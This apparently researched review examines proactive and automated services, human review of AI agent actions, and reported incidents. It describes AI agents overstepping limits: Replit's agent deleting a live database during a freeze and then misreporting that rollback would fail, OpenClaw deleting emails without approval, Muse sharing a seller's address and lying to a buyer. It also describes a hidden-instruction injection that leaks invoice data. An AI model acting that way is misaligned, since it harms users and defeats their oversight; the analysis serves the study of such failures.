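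The household trial may have benefited both the households and the company. Monthly bills fell by about $1.20 more for households on the call list than for the others, and the company's estimate of the value of each customer likely to leave rose by 2.1%. When the company also phoned those customers' friends, the estimate rose by 6.4%, without a larger discount for the household. But one of the best predictors of leaving was how far a household's bill exceeded the cheapest rival offer, so some of the households that stayed probably gave up a better deal.

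Ascarza advises firms to leave some customers alone. In the mobile trial, the worst results came from customers in the top fifth for both variable spending and spending beyond their plan. The call raised departures in this group from 6.8% to 14.3% and cost the company about $42 per customer over three months. The company would have done better not to call, but these customers were spending far more than their plan covered and had a lot to gain from finding out. An AI agent trained to minimise departures could learn not to tell them, without any manager deciding that it should.

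### Automatic bill payment

In all of these trials, the firm took the first step but the customer still made the decision. Automatic bill payment, a form of preset automation, makes each payment without involving the customer.

Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, found that households used 4.0% more electricity after signing up for automatic bill payment, and businesses used up to 8.1% more. Low-income customers who joined a scheme that spreads the cost of electricity evenly over the year used 6.7% more. Sexton attributes the increases to people becoming less aware of the price when they don't need to look at their bills.

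Customers chose whether to enrol in automatic payment, so assignment was not random. According to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015), Sexton used records from a South Carolina utility for 1994 to 2010 and compared the change in electricity use among customers who enrolled with the change among those who didn't. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between customers, such as house size, but not the effect of changes that coincide with enrolment. For example, new parents might sign up for automatic payment to save time and also start heating the house all day.

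If Sexton is right, the service made customers worse at managing their spending even though it paid every bill correctly. The extra electricity cost households an estimated $1.6 million in 2010. They got more heating or cooling for that money, and the service also spared them late payments and a monthly chore. Sexton suggests a compromise in which customers must open an email or text message, or click a link, before each payment goes through. This would make them look at the price, but anyone who missed the message would again risk paying late.

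Automation can also replace what people would otherwise have done themselves. In a study by Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2023), making the option to automatically pay only the minimum on a credit card less noticeable led people to choose larger automatic payments. But their debt didn't fall in the medium term, because they made fewer payments by hand.

### Automatic saving

Unlike automatic bill payment, automatic pension enrolment doesn't require the worker to sign up. UK law requires employers to enrol eligible workers, who then have a month to opt out with a full refund. For existing firms with 2 to 29 employees, the regulator set the starting date by the last two digits of the firm's payroll tax number, which made the date effectively random.

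Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, used these dates to compare people who had been in a pension longer with those who had joined more recently. The estimates exclude the roughly 14% of workers who opted out. In their revised figures, each extra month of enrolment added £33–39 to the average worker's pension savings and £7 to debts such as personal loans and overdrafts. Over the study's 41 months, this comes to roughly £1,350–1,600 more savings and £300 more debt.

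The scheme therefore worked, but less well than the pension balances alone would suggest. Only about £14 of the monthly saving came from the worker's own pay, and the rest came from the employer and tax relief. Workers' extra borrowing equalled about half of what they gave up.

One possible reason is that people didn't notice their pay had fallen and went on spending as before. Beshears and colleagues can't separate this from two other explanations. Workers may have sensibly decided to spend some of their new wealth early, or they may have borrowed to furnish a new home, since enrolment also made them slightly more likely to have a mortgage. There was little sign of distress. The increase in loans and overdrafts was concentrated among younger people and those with good credit scores. The share of workers who had defaulted on a debt in the previous six years fell by 1.6 percentage points over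 the 41 months, from about 16%, perhaps partly because people in difficulty could stop their contributions.

An earlier American study found no clear increase in debt. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Borrowing to Save?*, studied a natural experiment without random assignment, in which the U.S. Army began enrolling new civilian employees automatically. Four years after hiring, automatic enrolment had raised employees' total contributions by 4.1% of a year's salary. It had no significant effect on credit scores or on debts other than car loans and first mortgages. But the sample was much smaller than the UK one, and the results couldn't rule out extra debt of up to 28% of the added contributions. The UK estimate of about 20% is below that limit, so the two studies are compatible.

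Preventing one problem can also cause another. Beshears and colleagues (2024) cite research by Medina (2021), who found that reminders to pay credit card bills reduced late fees but increased overdraft fees on customers' bank accounts. A firm that measured only late fees would have missed the increase in overdraft fees.

### Less effort, less attention

A service that acts for people saves them effort, but that effort would often have led them to notice a mistake. For example, people who pay a bill by hand have to look at the amount, but if the payment is automatic, they may not learn about a wrong charge until their account runs low.

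If a service makes errors at a rate r, and the customer catches a share c of them, the rate of errors that nobody catches is

r × (1 − c)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a customer who pays by hand faces errors in 2% of payments and catches 80% of them, so they miss an error in 0.4% of payments. An automatic service halves the error rate to 1%, but the customer now checks so rarely that they catch only 20% of errors. They miss an error in 0.8% of payments, twice as many as before. A firm therefore can't judge an automatic service by its error rate alone.

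It can still make sense to stop checking. If each missed error costs $5, the extra 0.4% costs the customer 2 cents per payment, much less than a few minutes of their time is worth. If each one costs $3,000, the extra loss is $12 per payment and checking may be worthwhile. So people have good reason to ignore small automatic payments, but it would be risky to do the same with an agent that books holidays or moves savings.

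The evidence that automation makes people less attentive to costs is fairly good, at least for electricity. Sexton inferred lower attention from higher electricity use, though, and inattention is only one possible explanation for the UK debt. It is reasonable to infer that people also miss more errors, but none of these studies counted missed errors.

### Field experiments with AI agents

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that handled some customer service chats on its shopping platform Taobao. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report that the company randomly assigned 302 service workers to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The experiment covered 680,676 chats. The service was reactive because customers started the chats. The agent had considerable autonomy, but it handled only standard problems, which made up less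 than a tenth of all chats, and workers could take over when they or the software noticed something going wrong.

The agent made chats shorter and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat it handled. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, so these ratings should be read with some caution, although the share who gave a rating was similar in both groups.

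Human review worked well when the agent met a problem it couldn't solve. It worked less well when the software called in a worker because the customer was already annoyed. In those cases, workers wrote fewer messages and made less effort to gather information and suggest solutions. Workers who took over on their own initiative, before the customer became annoyed, did better. But they had little financial reason to do so, because they earned the same for a standard chat whether they or the agent handled it.

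The workers used the time they saved to focus on the chats that only they could handle. They switched away from these chats less often, which helped those customers. But with their attention there, they stepped in too late for some customers whose chats they were supervising. Across all chats, service became faster without a material change in quality.

Project Deal comes closer to an agent acting alone for a customer. In that trial, people with weaker Claude agents got worse prices. Anthropic found that the average price was $24.18 when a strong agent sold to a weak one, compared with $18.63 when both were strong. The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice, which fits the idea that people stop watching closely when something else does the work. But nobody in the trial bargained in person, so it can't show whether they would have noticed a bad deal they had made themselves.

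AI can also help people without acting for them. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, that could appeal against their property tax. Access to a chatbot raised the share that filed an appeal without hiring a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%, counting all appeals filed, whether or not they succeeded. The chatbot seems to have helped people judge the information themselves, so they stayed involved. The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, who might gain more from a service that filed the appeal for them.

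None of these experiments tested an AI system that decided on its own to change a real customer's account, which is where proactive service could do the most good and the most harm.

### How far the older findings carry over

The older studies are most useful as evidence of how customers behave. Customers who stay with a firm out of habit may leave when a call centre or an AI agent prompts them to reconsider. People are also likely to pay less attention to anything that someone else handles for them. There is no obvious reason why better software would change either tendency.

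The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over. Getting a phone call from a salesperson in 2014 was different from getting a message that an AI agent has written for one customer. An agent could also choose more carefully which customers to contact. In the mobile trial, customers with steady spending and little overspending left slightly less often after a call (8.1% compared with 8.8%), though the difference could be due to chance. If an agent could reliably identify such customers, it might avoid most of the damage, at least to the firm.

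An agent could also change a customer's plan instead of recommending the change. This might have kept more of the mobile customers, because no sales call would have made them reconsider. But spending was already falling for 56% of them, and some might have paid a higher fixed fee for credit they no longer needed. They could have switched back at the end of any month, but only if they had noticed the change.

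Customers' inattention may be a bigger problem with AI agents than with automatic payments. A standing order does the same thing every month, so the customer knows roughly what to expect, but an agent that chooses what to do and when can make mistakes the customer has never seen before. The savings app Hello Digit, which decided how much money to move, was closer to such an agent than to a standing order. On the other hand, an agent could alert the customer to the occasional bill that looks wrong and handle the rest silently. The automatic payments in Sexton's study had no such feature, so their effect on electricity use may be larger than a well-designed agent's would be.

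Customers' agents could also change the results by comparing prices every month. The mobile company depended partly on customers not thinking about their plans that often. A firm whose customers used such agents would gain little from keeping quiet about a better deal.

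## Surveys of what customers would delegate, and records of what they approve

Researchers have found that people tend to be cautious in surveys about letting a system act for them in general, but then approve most of what an agent asks permission to do.

### Shopping by prediction

Some people would rather not choose for themselves. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2014) argues that they may lack attention or information, or distrust their own judgement, and that insisting they choose can itself be paternalistic. He thinks whether to require a choice depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm a mistake would do.

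He also surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 500 Americans on "predictive shopping", in which a seller ships and charges for goods it predicts a person wants. In one case, a bookseller's algorithm picked the books. In another, a home monitor ordered soap and toilet paper when they ran out. Customers could return anything or leave the programme.

| | Would sign up | Would approve if enrolled without explicit consent |
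|---|---|---|
| Books | 41% | 29% |
| Household goods | 38% | 31% |

Consent made a clear difference for books, but the difference for household goods was only 7 points, not far outside what chance could produce, given the survey's 4.5-point margin of error. Still, nearly a third of people didn't mind a company charging them for things they had never agreed to buy.

The type of product hardly mattered in the national survey, but it did when he put the same questions to university students in a smaller, informal survey. Most of the students rejected predictive shopping for books, while 69% approved of automatic household purchases even without consent. He suggested that younger people were becoming keener on the idea, particularly for goods that are a chore to buy, though one informal survey of students can't show a trend.

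The question's wording probably made the idea more attractive than a real service would be. The bookseller "knew" what the customer would buy, so respondents didn't have to think about wrong guesses. A real bookseller would sometimes send the wrong book, and the customer would have to post it back.

### Asking about AI assistants

In early 2025 Gartner surveyed more than 4,800 customers, and half were willing to use a generative AI assistant in customer service interactions, according to the trade news site CX Dive. CXM's *Over 50% of Customers Want AI to Talk for Them, Says Gartner* gives the figure as 51%, but describes these customers as happy to let an assistant handle the interactions "on their behalf". That is a much bigger step, since someone might use an assistant to word a complaint without wanting it to settle the dispute alone. Gartner's June 2025 release describes customers as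 "willing to adopt" an assistant, which could mean either using its help or letting it act for them (Gartner, 2025).

Willingness also varied with how people had last contacted a company. It was 76% among those who had mainly used social media and 35% among those who had mainly used the phone. Gartner thinks phone users are reluctant because their calls usually go well, but they may also be older.

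People seemed much more hostile to AI in an earlier Gartner survey. In December 2023, 64% of 5,728 respondents said they would prefer companies not to use it in customer service, as TechRadar's *Survey finds most people would rather switch companies than deal with AI* reports. Opinion may have softened since then, but the questions were also different. People were asked in the earlier survey what they wanted companies to do, and in the later one what they would be willing to use.

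Gartner's 2026 surveys suggest that customers' willingness to deal with AI is conditional. When Gartner (2026) asked customers who didn't want to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a person. In September, Gartner (2026) reported that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and warned that stated willingness shows potential demand rather than actual use. An agent that rebooks customers before they know there is a problem is harder to avoid than a chatbot they dislike.

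These answers are weak evidence of whether people would let an agent spend their money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Before the day began, 35 of them set standing rules for the agent, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

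Thirty-one of the 35 respondents chose "ask" for spending money, so at most four would have let the agent spend freely. The same number chose "ask" for sending or publishing information, and 29 chose it for deleting things. Respondents were stricter about access to private information, with 23 choosing "ask" and ten choosing "never".

Before the day began, participants had also judged examples of the agent's actions, but these judgments didn't always predict what they approved. In 56 cases, the agent asked to do something that the participant hadn't requested and had earlier said it should never do. Participants approved 24 of those requests. A survey of how people feel about a described service therefore can't show what they will accept when an agent makes a specific request during a busy day.

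### Ways to review an action

"Ask" means approval by the customer before an action takes effect, which is only one form of human review. An airline could supervise its agent on the night of a cancellation in several ways:

| Form of review | How it might work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customer approval | The agent proposes the 9.30 flight and waits for the passenger to accept | The passenger is asleep, or accepts without reading |
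| Employee approval | A supervisor checks each rebooking before it goes through | The supervisor knows the airline's rules but not the passenger's plans |
| Spending limit | The agent can spend up to $200 per passenger without approval | Several purchases of $150 can each pass |
| Later sampling | Staff check some of the rebookings in the morning | Passengers outside the sample get no help |
| Period for undoing | The passenger can reverse the change free of charge for 12 hours | The passenger doesn't notice the change in time |

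*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and handles exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets its goals and reviews overall results. Reviewing only overall results takes little effort, but it reveals harm to individuals late. The paper therefore suggests combining the three according to what is at stake, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people.

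Yan suggests that reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them. Users have to respond less often, but only because the system treats silence as consent. That may be reasonable for a calendar entry when the user is at their desk, but not for a new flight when the passenger is in bed.

### What experienced users approve

The most detailed records of how people supervise agents come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

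Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people gradually switch from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. Such people may have been more trusting from the start.

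It is also unclear whether airline passengers or bank customers would learn to supervise an agent in this way. Users interrupted Claude Code most often to correct it or supply missing technical information (32% of cases). Programmers know their own projects and can test the agent's code before using it, whereas most passengers don't know the airline's fare rules and can't test a booking.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 steps taken by agents that its customers had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering, while customer service, finance and online shopping each made up a few percent at most. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of steps, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the steps and tended to overestimate human involvement, so 73% is probably too high.

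The share of tasks that include an irreversible step may be much higher than the 0.8% of steps that are irreversible, because an agent may take many harmless steps before a consequential one. If the average task takes ten steps and no task has more than one irreversible step, 8% of tasks include one.

### How often people catch a bad request

Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% by August. Most of the requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often.

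Usage records show what people approved, but not whether they read the request or should have refused it. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

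An automatic filter, which uses an AI model to decide whether to block an action, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the filter missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic ran the study to justify replacing manual approval with the filter as Claude Code's default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and people protecting their own work might do better. The decline over a session is stronger evidence, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

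Part of the problem may be automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort or when they thought more highly of AI. An airline that lets passengers accept a new flight with one tap, but makes them phone to reject it, would encourage the same behaviour.

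Some people are more prone to this than others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four studies that didn't find it, experts did tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check carefully. So an employee who knows refunds well may be a better reviewer than these experiments suggest, at least until the work becomes routine.

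In Yan's experiment, 34 participants had to approve or refuse every action. They let the agent carry out 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for, and spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. These approvals were not necessarily mistakes, because people may welcome something they didn't request. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless. Without that action, the figure falls to 32%. But 12 participants let the agent read their private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

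The 35 people who had set their own rules did worse at stopping unrequested actions. When they had set a rule to "ask" and had to decide on such an action, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan can't say why, and the comparison covers only the actions they had chosen to decide case by case. All the groups reported feeling in control, so a firm can't treat that feeling as evidence that customers are stopping bad actions.

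### When the request leaves out what matters

Even a careful reviewer can approve a bad action if the request doesn't show what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file's name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

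In a November study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Hossain and colleagues assigned the volunteers to four groups that saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
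| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information made reviewers more accurate but slower. Reviewers did best with the last version, although its advantage over the log could be due to chance. These results may be optimistic, because reviewers have good reason to stay alert when every other request is bad. In Anthropic's experiment, where each tester saw only one bad request, testers caught a far smaller share.

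### The cost of checking everything

Suppose a firm's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and an employee spends 30 seconds checking each one. The checks would take about 83 hours a day, which is more than ten reviewers could do in eight hours each without a break. At the median times in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the total would be 45 hours with a short description and 107 hours with the full log. The firm could avoid this expense by asking customers to approve the actions, but the customers would then spend the 83 hours between them.

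How many mistakes this catches depends on how well the reviewers work. Suppose 0.5% of the actions, or 50 a day, are wrong. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch about seven of them, or one for about every 12 hours of work. Reviewers as good as the best group in the table would catch about 38, or one for every 2.4 hours. At $30 an hour, each mistake caught would cost roughly $370 with the first group and $73 with the second. Checking every action could be worthwhile for an agent that moves savings, but hardly for one that hands out $10 vouchers.

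Reviewers also stop correct actions. If they rejected legitimate requests as often as the best group did, they would block about 1,400 correct actions a day. They would probably reject far fewer, because they would expect fewer bad ones. But even if they rejected only 3%, as Claude Code's users do, they would reject about 300 actions a day, of which at most 50 could be mistakes by the agent.

It makes more sense to review only actions that are costly or hard to reverse. If 500 of the 10,000 actions fall into this group, spending three minutes on each would take 25 hours a day, or about three reviewers. They would have time to read the customer's history and judge whether the action makes sense. Mistakes in the other 9,500 would cost less or be easier to undo, so the firm could reasonably accept more of them.

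Those small mistakes can still add up. If the agent overcharges 0.5% of the other 9,500 customers by $10, they lose a total of about $475 a day, or more than $170,000 a year, and few will lose enough to complain. Checking a random 2% of these actions would take about an hour and a half a day and might reveal the problem, but the firm would still have to find and repay everyone else it had overcharged. An action that could be reversed still does lasting harm if the customer never notices it.

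A system also has to decide which actions to show a person, and it will sometimes be wrong. Yan used a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences. In a simulation in which a user had forbidden one kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that could carry it out. The first version of Claude Code's filter let through 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, for example because they had approved something similar before.

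A series of harmless steps can also get past this kind of review, as with the auditor's file. A system that tracks where information came from could help. Hossain and colleagues built one that detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a test, but a reviewer would never have seen the other 13.

Failures are hardest to catch when the agent does nothing. If the airline's agent wrongly decides to leave a passenger alone and the last seat goes to someone else, no action appears in the review queue, whatever the spending limit or sample size. To find such cases, staff would have to sample passengers from cancelled flights, including those the agent never contacted.

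## Reported incidents in which automated services acted wrongly

Some mistakes get past every check and reach customers. A few have become public, usually because a regulator investigated or the customer posted about it. One of the best documented did not involve a language model.

### A savings app that overdrew its customers

Hello Digit was an app for people who had trouble saving. Customers had to give it access to their checking accounts. Its algorithm used each account's history to work out when the customer could spare money and how much, then moved that amount to an account in the company's name. The service was proactive and highly autonomous, because customers agreed to the overall scheme but didn't request or approve individual transfers.

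Hello Digit promised never to move more money than a customer could afford, and to refund the bank's fee if it caused an overdraft. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Hello Digit, LLC*, which summarises the bureau's August 2022 order, the app routinely caused overdrafts and the company did not always refund the fees. The bureau also found that the company received complaints about overdrafts daily. The company had received nearly 70,000 refund requests since 2017, or more than 30 a day.

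Horvitz's threshold shows why the algorithm had to be very accurate. Suppose moving $50 into savings is worth $1 to a customer who can spare the money but triggers a $35 overdraft fee for one who can't. The app should then move the money only if the probability that the customer can spare it is at least 35/36, or about 97%. A reliable refund would make mistakes much less costly and justify a lower threshold, so the guarantee was important to the service's safety.

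But NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action* (2022), which quotes the order at length, reports that under this guarantee the company refunded each customer for no more than two overdrafts. It also refused refunds to customers who had disconnected their bank account or cancelled their subscription because of an overdraft. The two-refund limit lasted until at least mid-2020, according to Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022).

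The company also kept much of the interest on customers' savings after telling them that it wouldn't. It therefore had an incentive to move more money, because it earned more by doing so, while customers paid for any overdraft it refused to refund. The CFPB did not find that the company had tuned the algorithm to exploit this.

According to Vixio, the company estimated that its service caused overdrafts for 1–2% of users. Vixio doesn't give the period, which matters because 1–2% of users every month would be far worse than 1–2% over the service's lifetime. The company also says it helped customers save more than $7.6 billion. Most users may well have benefited, although some would have saved part of that money anyway.

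The order required the company to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose refund requests it had denied, and a penalty of $2.7 million, about 40 times as much. At $35 each, $68,145 would cover fewer than 2,000 fees. The redress excluded customers who had never asked for a refund. The CFPB penalised the company for deceiving customers, not for the poor predictions themselves.

### A database deleted during a freeze

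In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. After nine days' work on a database of business contacts, he told the agent to freeze the code and make no changes without his explicit permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent then wiped live data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

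Lemkin had stated the limit clearly, but nothing outside the language model enforced it. The agent could still run commands on the live database, which Replit had not automatically separated from the development copy. If the database had blocked all changes during the freeze, the agent could not have deleted the records.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. A reversible action does permanent damage if the customer believes it can't be undone, so the agent that made a mistake shouldn't be the customer's only source of advice on how to repair it.

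The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This explains very little, because a language model can produce plausible but false accounts of its own behaviour.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The main harm to Lemkin seems to have been lost time and worry. Leo's Lightbulbs, a newsletter, reports that Replit refunded him, but Fortune and Tom's Hardware don't mention a refund.

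### An instruction that disappeared

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta who works on keeping AI systems in line with their users' intentions, connected OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it deleted hundreds of messages without her approval.

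Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that compaction made the agent lose her instruction to wait. In compaction, the software compresses the earlier text of a session that has reached the limit of what a language model can work with at once. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction.

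Yue noticed almost immediately but couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer and shut down the processes there. Windows Central doesn't report whether she got the emails back.

Before the incident, she had also tried to prevent this kind of behaviour by removing every instruction she could find in the agent's files that told it to be proactive. Afterwards, the agent stored a new rule to get explicit approval before acting. That may help, but the rule is more text that the model has to read and follow. Tang and colleagues' proposal to keep permissions in a separate record would be safer, provided the software checked the record before every deletion. A simpler solution would have been to let the agent read the inbox but not change it, since it didn't need to delete anything to make suggestions.

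### An address sent to a buyer

On 22 September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal assistant that can act for its users. Within days, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, found that it had invited a stranger to his home. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) confirms that Muse shared Robb's address and arranged the visit without his knowledge.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, describes how a seller called Robb let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. When a buyer called Usman asked whether it was available, Muse agreed a price and sent him Robb's address. Usman arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter, and Muse falsely told him that Robb was there. Usman gave up after 20 minutes. Robb did not message him personally until 24 hours later.

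It is less clear what Robb had authorised. He had entered his address as the pickup location, but says he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers or to accept offers without asking. Buyers eventually need a pickup address, so Muse's designers might reasonably have treated entering one as permission to share it, though Robb might just as reasonably have expected to approve the sale first. In September, Sood reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. According to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), Meta's David Singleton responded that in similar complaints Muse had repeatedly turned out to be following users' direct instructions.

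Even if Robb did give permission to share the address, Muse should have told him that a buyer was coming. Nobody could take the address back once Usman had it, but a notification would have taken Robb a few seconds to read and let him go home, postpone the visit or cancel it.

### Seventy-two eggs

In a smaller incident in November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith gave his AI agent a photo of a shopping list, and the agent added four cartons of 18 eggs to his online cart, although eggs were not on the list. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why*, based on Smith's screenshots, that Smith checked out the cart himself. He therefore had a chance to review the order but apparently didn't notice the eggs until they reached his house.

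The loss was trivial, but it fits the experiments on approval, in which people often accepted actions they hadn't asked for. A list of only the items that differed from the photo would have been much easier to check than a full cart.

Firms' own AI agents have attracted attention mainly for giving customers false information. In July 2026, for example, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its agent after the agent confirmed a price rise that was really a typing error in an email. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the email gave the new price for 24 rolls instead of 48. The agent didn't change the customer's account. Firms' agents probably also make wrong refunds and charges, but a customer may not know whether software or an employee was responsible, and the firm has little reason to publicise the error.

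### How the cases compare

| | Hello Digit | Replit | OpenClaw | Muse | Eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The algorithm's estimate that the customer had money to spare | Lemkin's project, though the exact cause is unclear | Yue's request for suggestions | A buyer's message | A photo of a shopping list |
| What the customer had authorised | Automatic transfers, on a promise that they would be affordable | No changes without permission | Suggestions only | Managing the listing, though Robb and Meta may disagree about the address | Buying what was on the list |
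| Missing or failed check | A reliable test of what the customer could spare | A block on changes to live data | A block on deletions | Robb's approval, or at least a notification | Smith's look at the cart |
| Time to detection | Daily complaints for years before the order | Found when Lemkin returned | Almost immediate | About a day | Apparently on delivery |
| Could it be undone? | The transfer could, but the fee needed a refund | Yes | Not reported | No | Not reported |
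| Who bore the cost | Customers, then the company | Lemkin in time, and Replit if it refunded him | Yue | Robb and the buyer | Smith, as far as is known |

Only Hello Digit clearly acted on its own initiative. Muse was responding to a buyer, although it then made decisions that Robb says he had kept for himself, and the other three agents were already working on a customer's request. These cases are therefore better evidence about the risks of autonomy than about the risks of initiative. American Airlines' rebooking tool, AURA, is a better example of the risks of initiative.

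More careful instructions would probably not have helped Lemkin or Yue, who had each told their agent to wait. They needed a limit that would hold even if the model lost or did not follow those instructions. Robb's problem was different, because a technical block works only if someone has decided what the agent may do.

### Agents inside bank accounts

By October 2026, several large US banks were worried enough about customers' agents to restrict them. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that major banks were finding third-party AI agents inside customer accounts, and that some seemed to be acting independently of their users' instructions. Bank executives called the situation horrifying. The article relies on unnamed sources for these claims and does not report the number of cases or any losses.

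In most of the cases of "unauthorised" access Mills describes, the customer had authorised the access by giving an agent their username and password, but the bank had not, since most banks require people to log in themselves. Agents that exceed a customer's instructions are a separate problem, and the evidence for it is weaker.

This distinction may also explain why two statements about Morgan Stanley seem to conflict. Mills's sources said the bank had begun blocking third-party agents, but a spokesperson said it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both could be true if the bank was blocking agents that its customers had chosen to use, or was acting before any harm occurred.

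The banks had trouble telling whether a customer had directed an action because an agent that logs in with the customer's password can look just like the customer. If $2,000 leaves an account, the customer may have told the agent to send it, or told the agent to "sort out my savings" and let it decide how. The agent may also have misread a request, or a criminal may have taken control of it. In every case, the bank sees a valid login and a transfer, but the instructions are in a conversation on another company's system. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same problem in shopping, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

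If the banks often can't tell whether a customer directed an action, they also can't be sure that an agent acted independently when it seemed to.

The restrictions differ in detail. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes three of them:

- Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in to accounts or carry out transactions. Customers can still give certain outside providers limited, read-only access to their information.
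- Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account.
- JPMorgan Chase is keeping outside agents off its systems until it has built its own tools to protect customers.

According to Mills, most banks already allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it, much as they do for budgeting apps. Read-only access would also have protected Yue's inbox. An agent with this access can still notice a problem and tell the customer, so the banks have restricted an agent's autonomy much more than its initiative.

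### Security or cheap deposits

The banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle money to accounts that pay more. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could find accounts paying 3.3–5%. Over a year, $10,000 would earn $10 in the average checking account and $330–500 in the accounts an agent could find.

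JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying customers 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. He also warned that losing cheap deposits could affect the lending they fund, which would matter to people who never use an agent.

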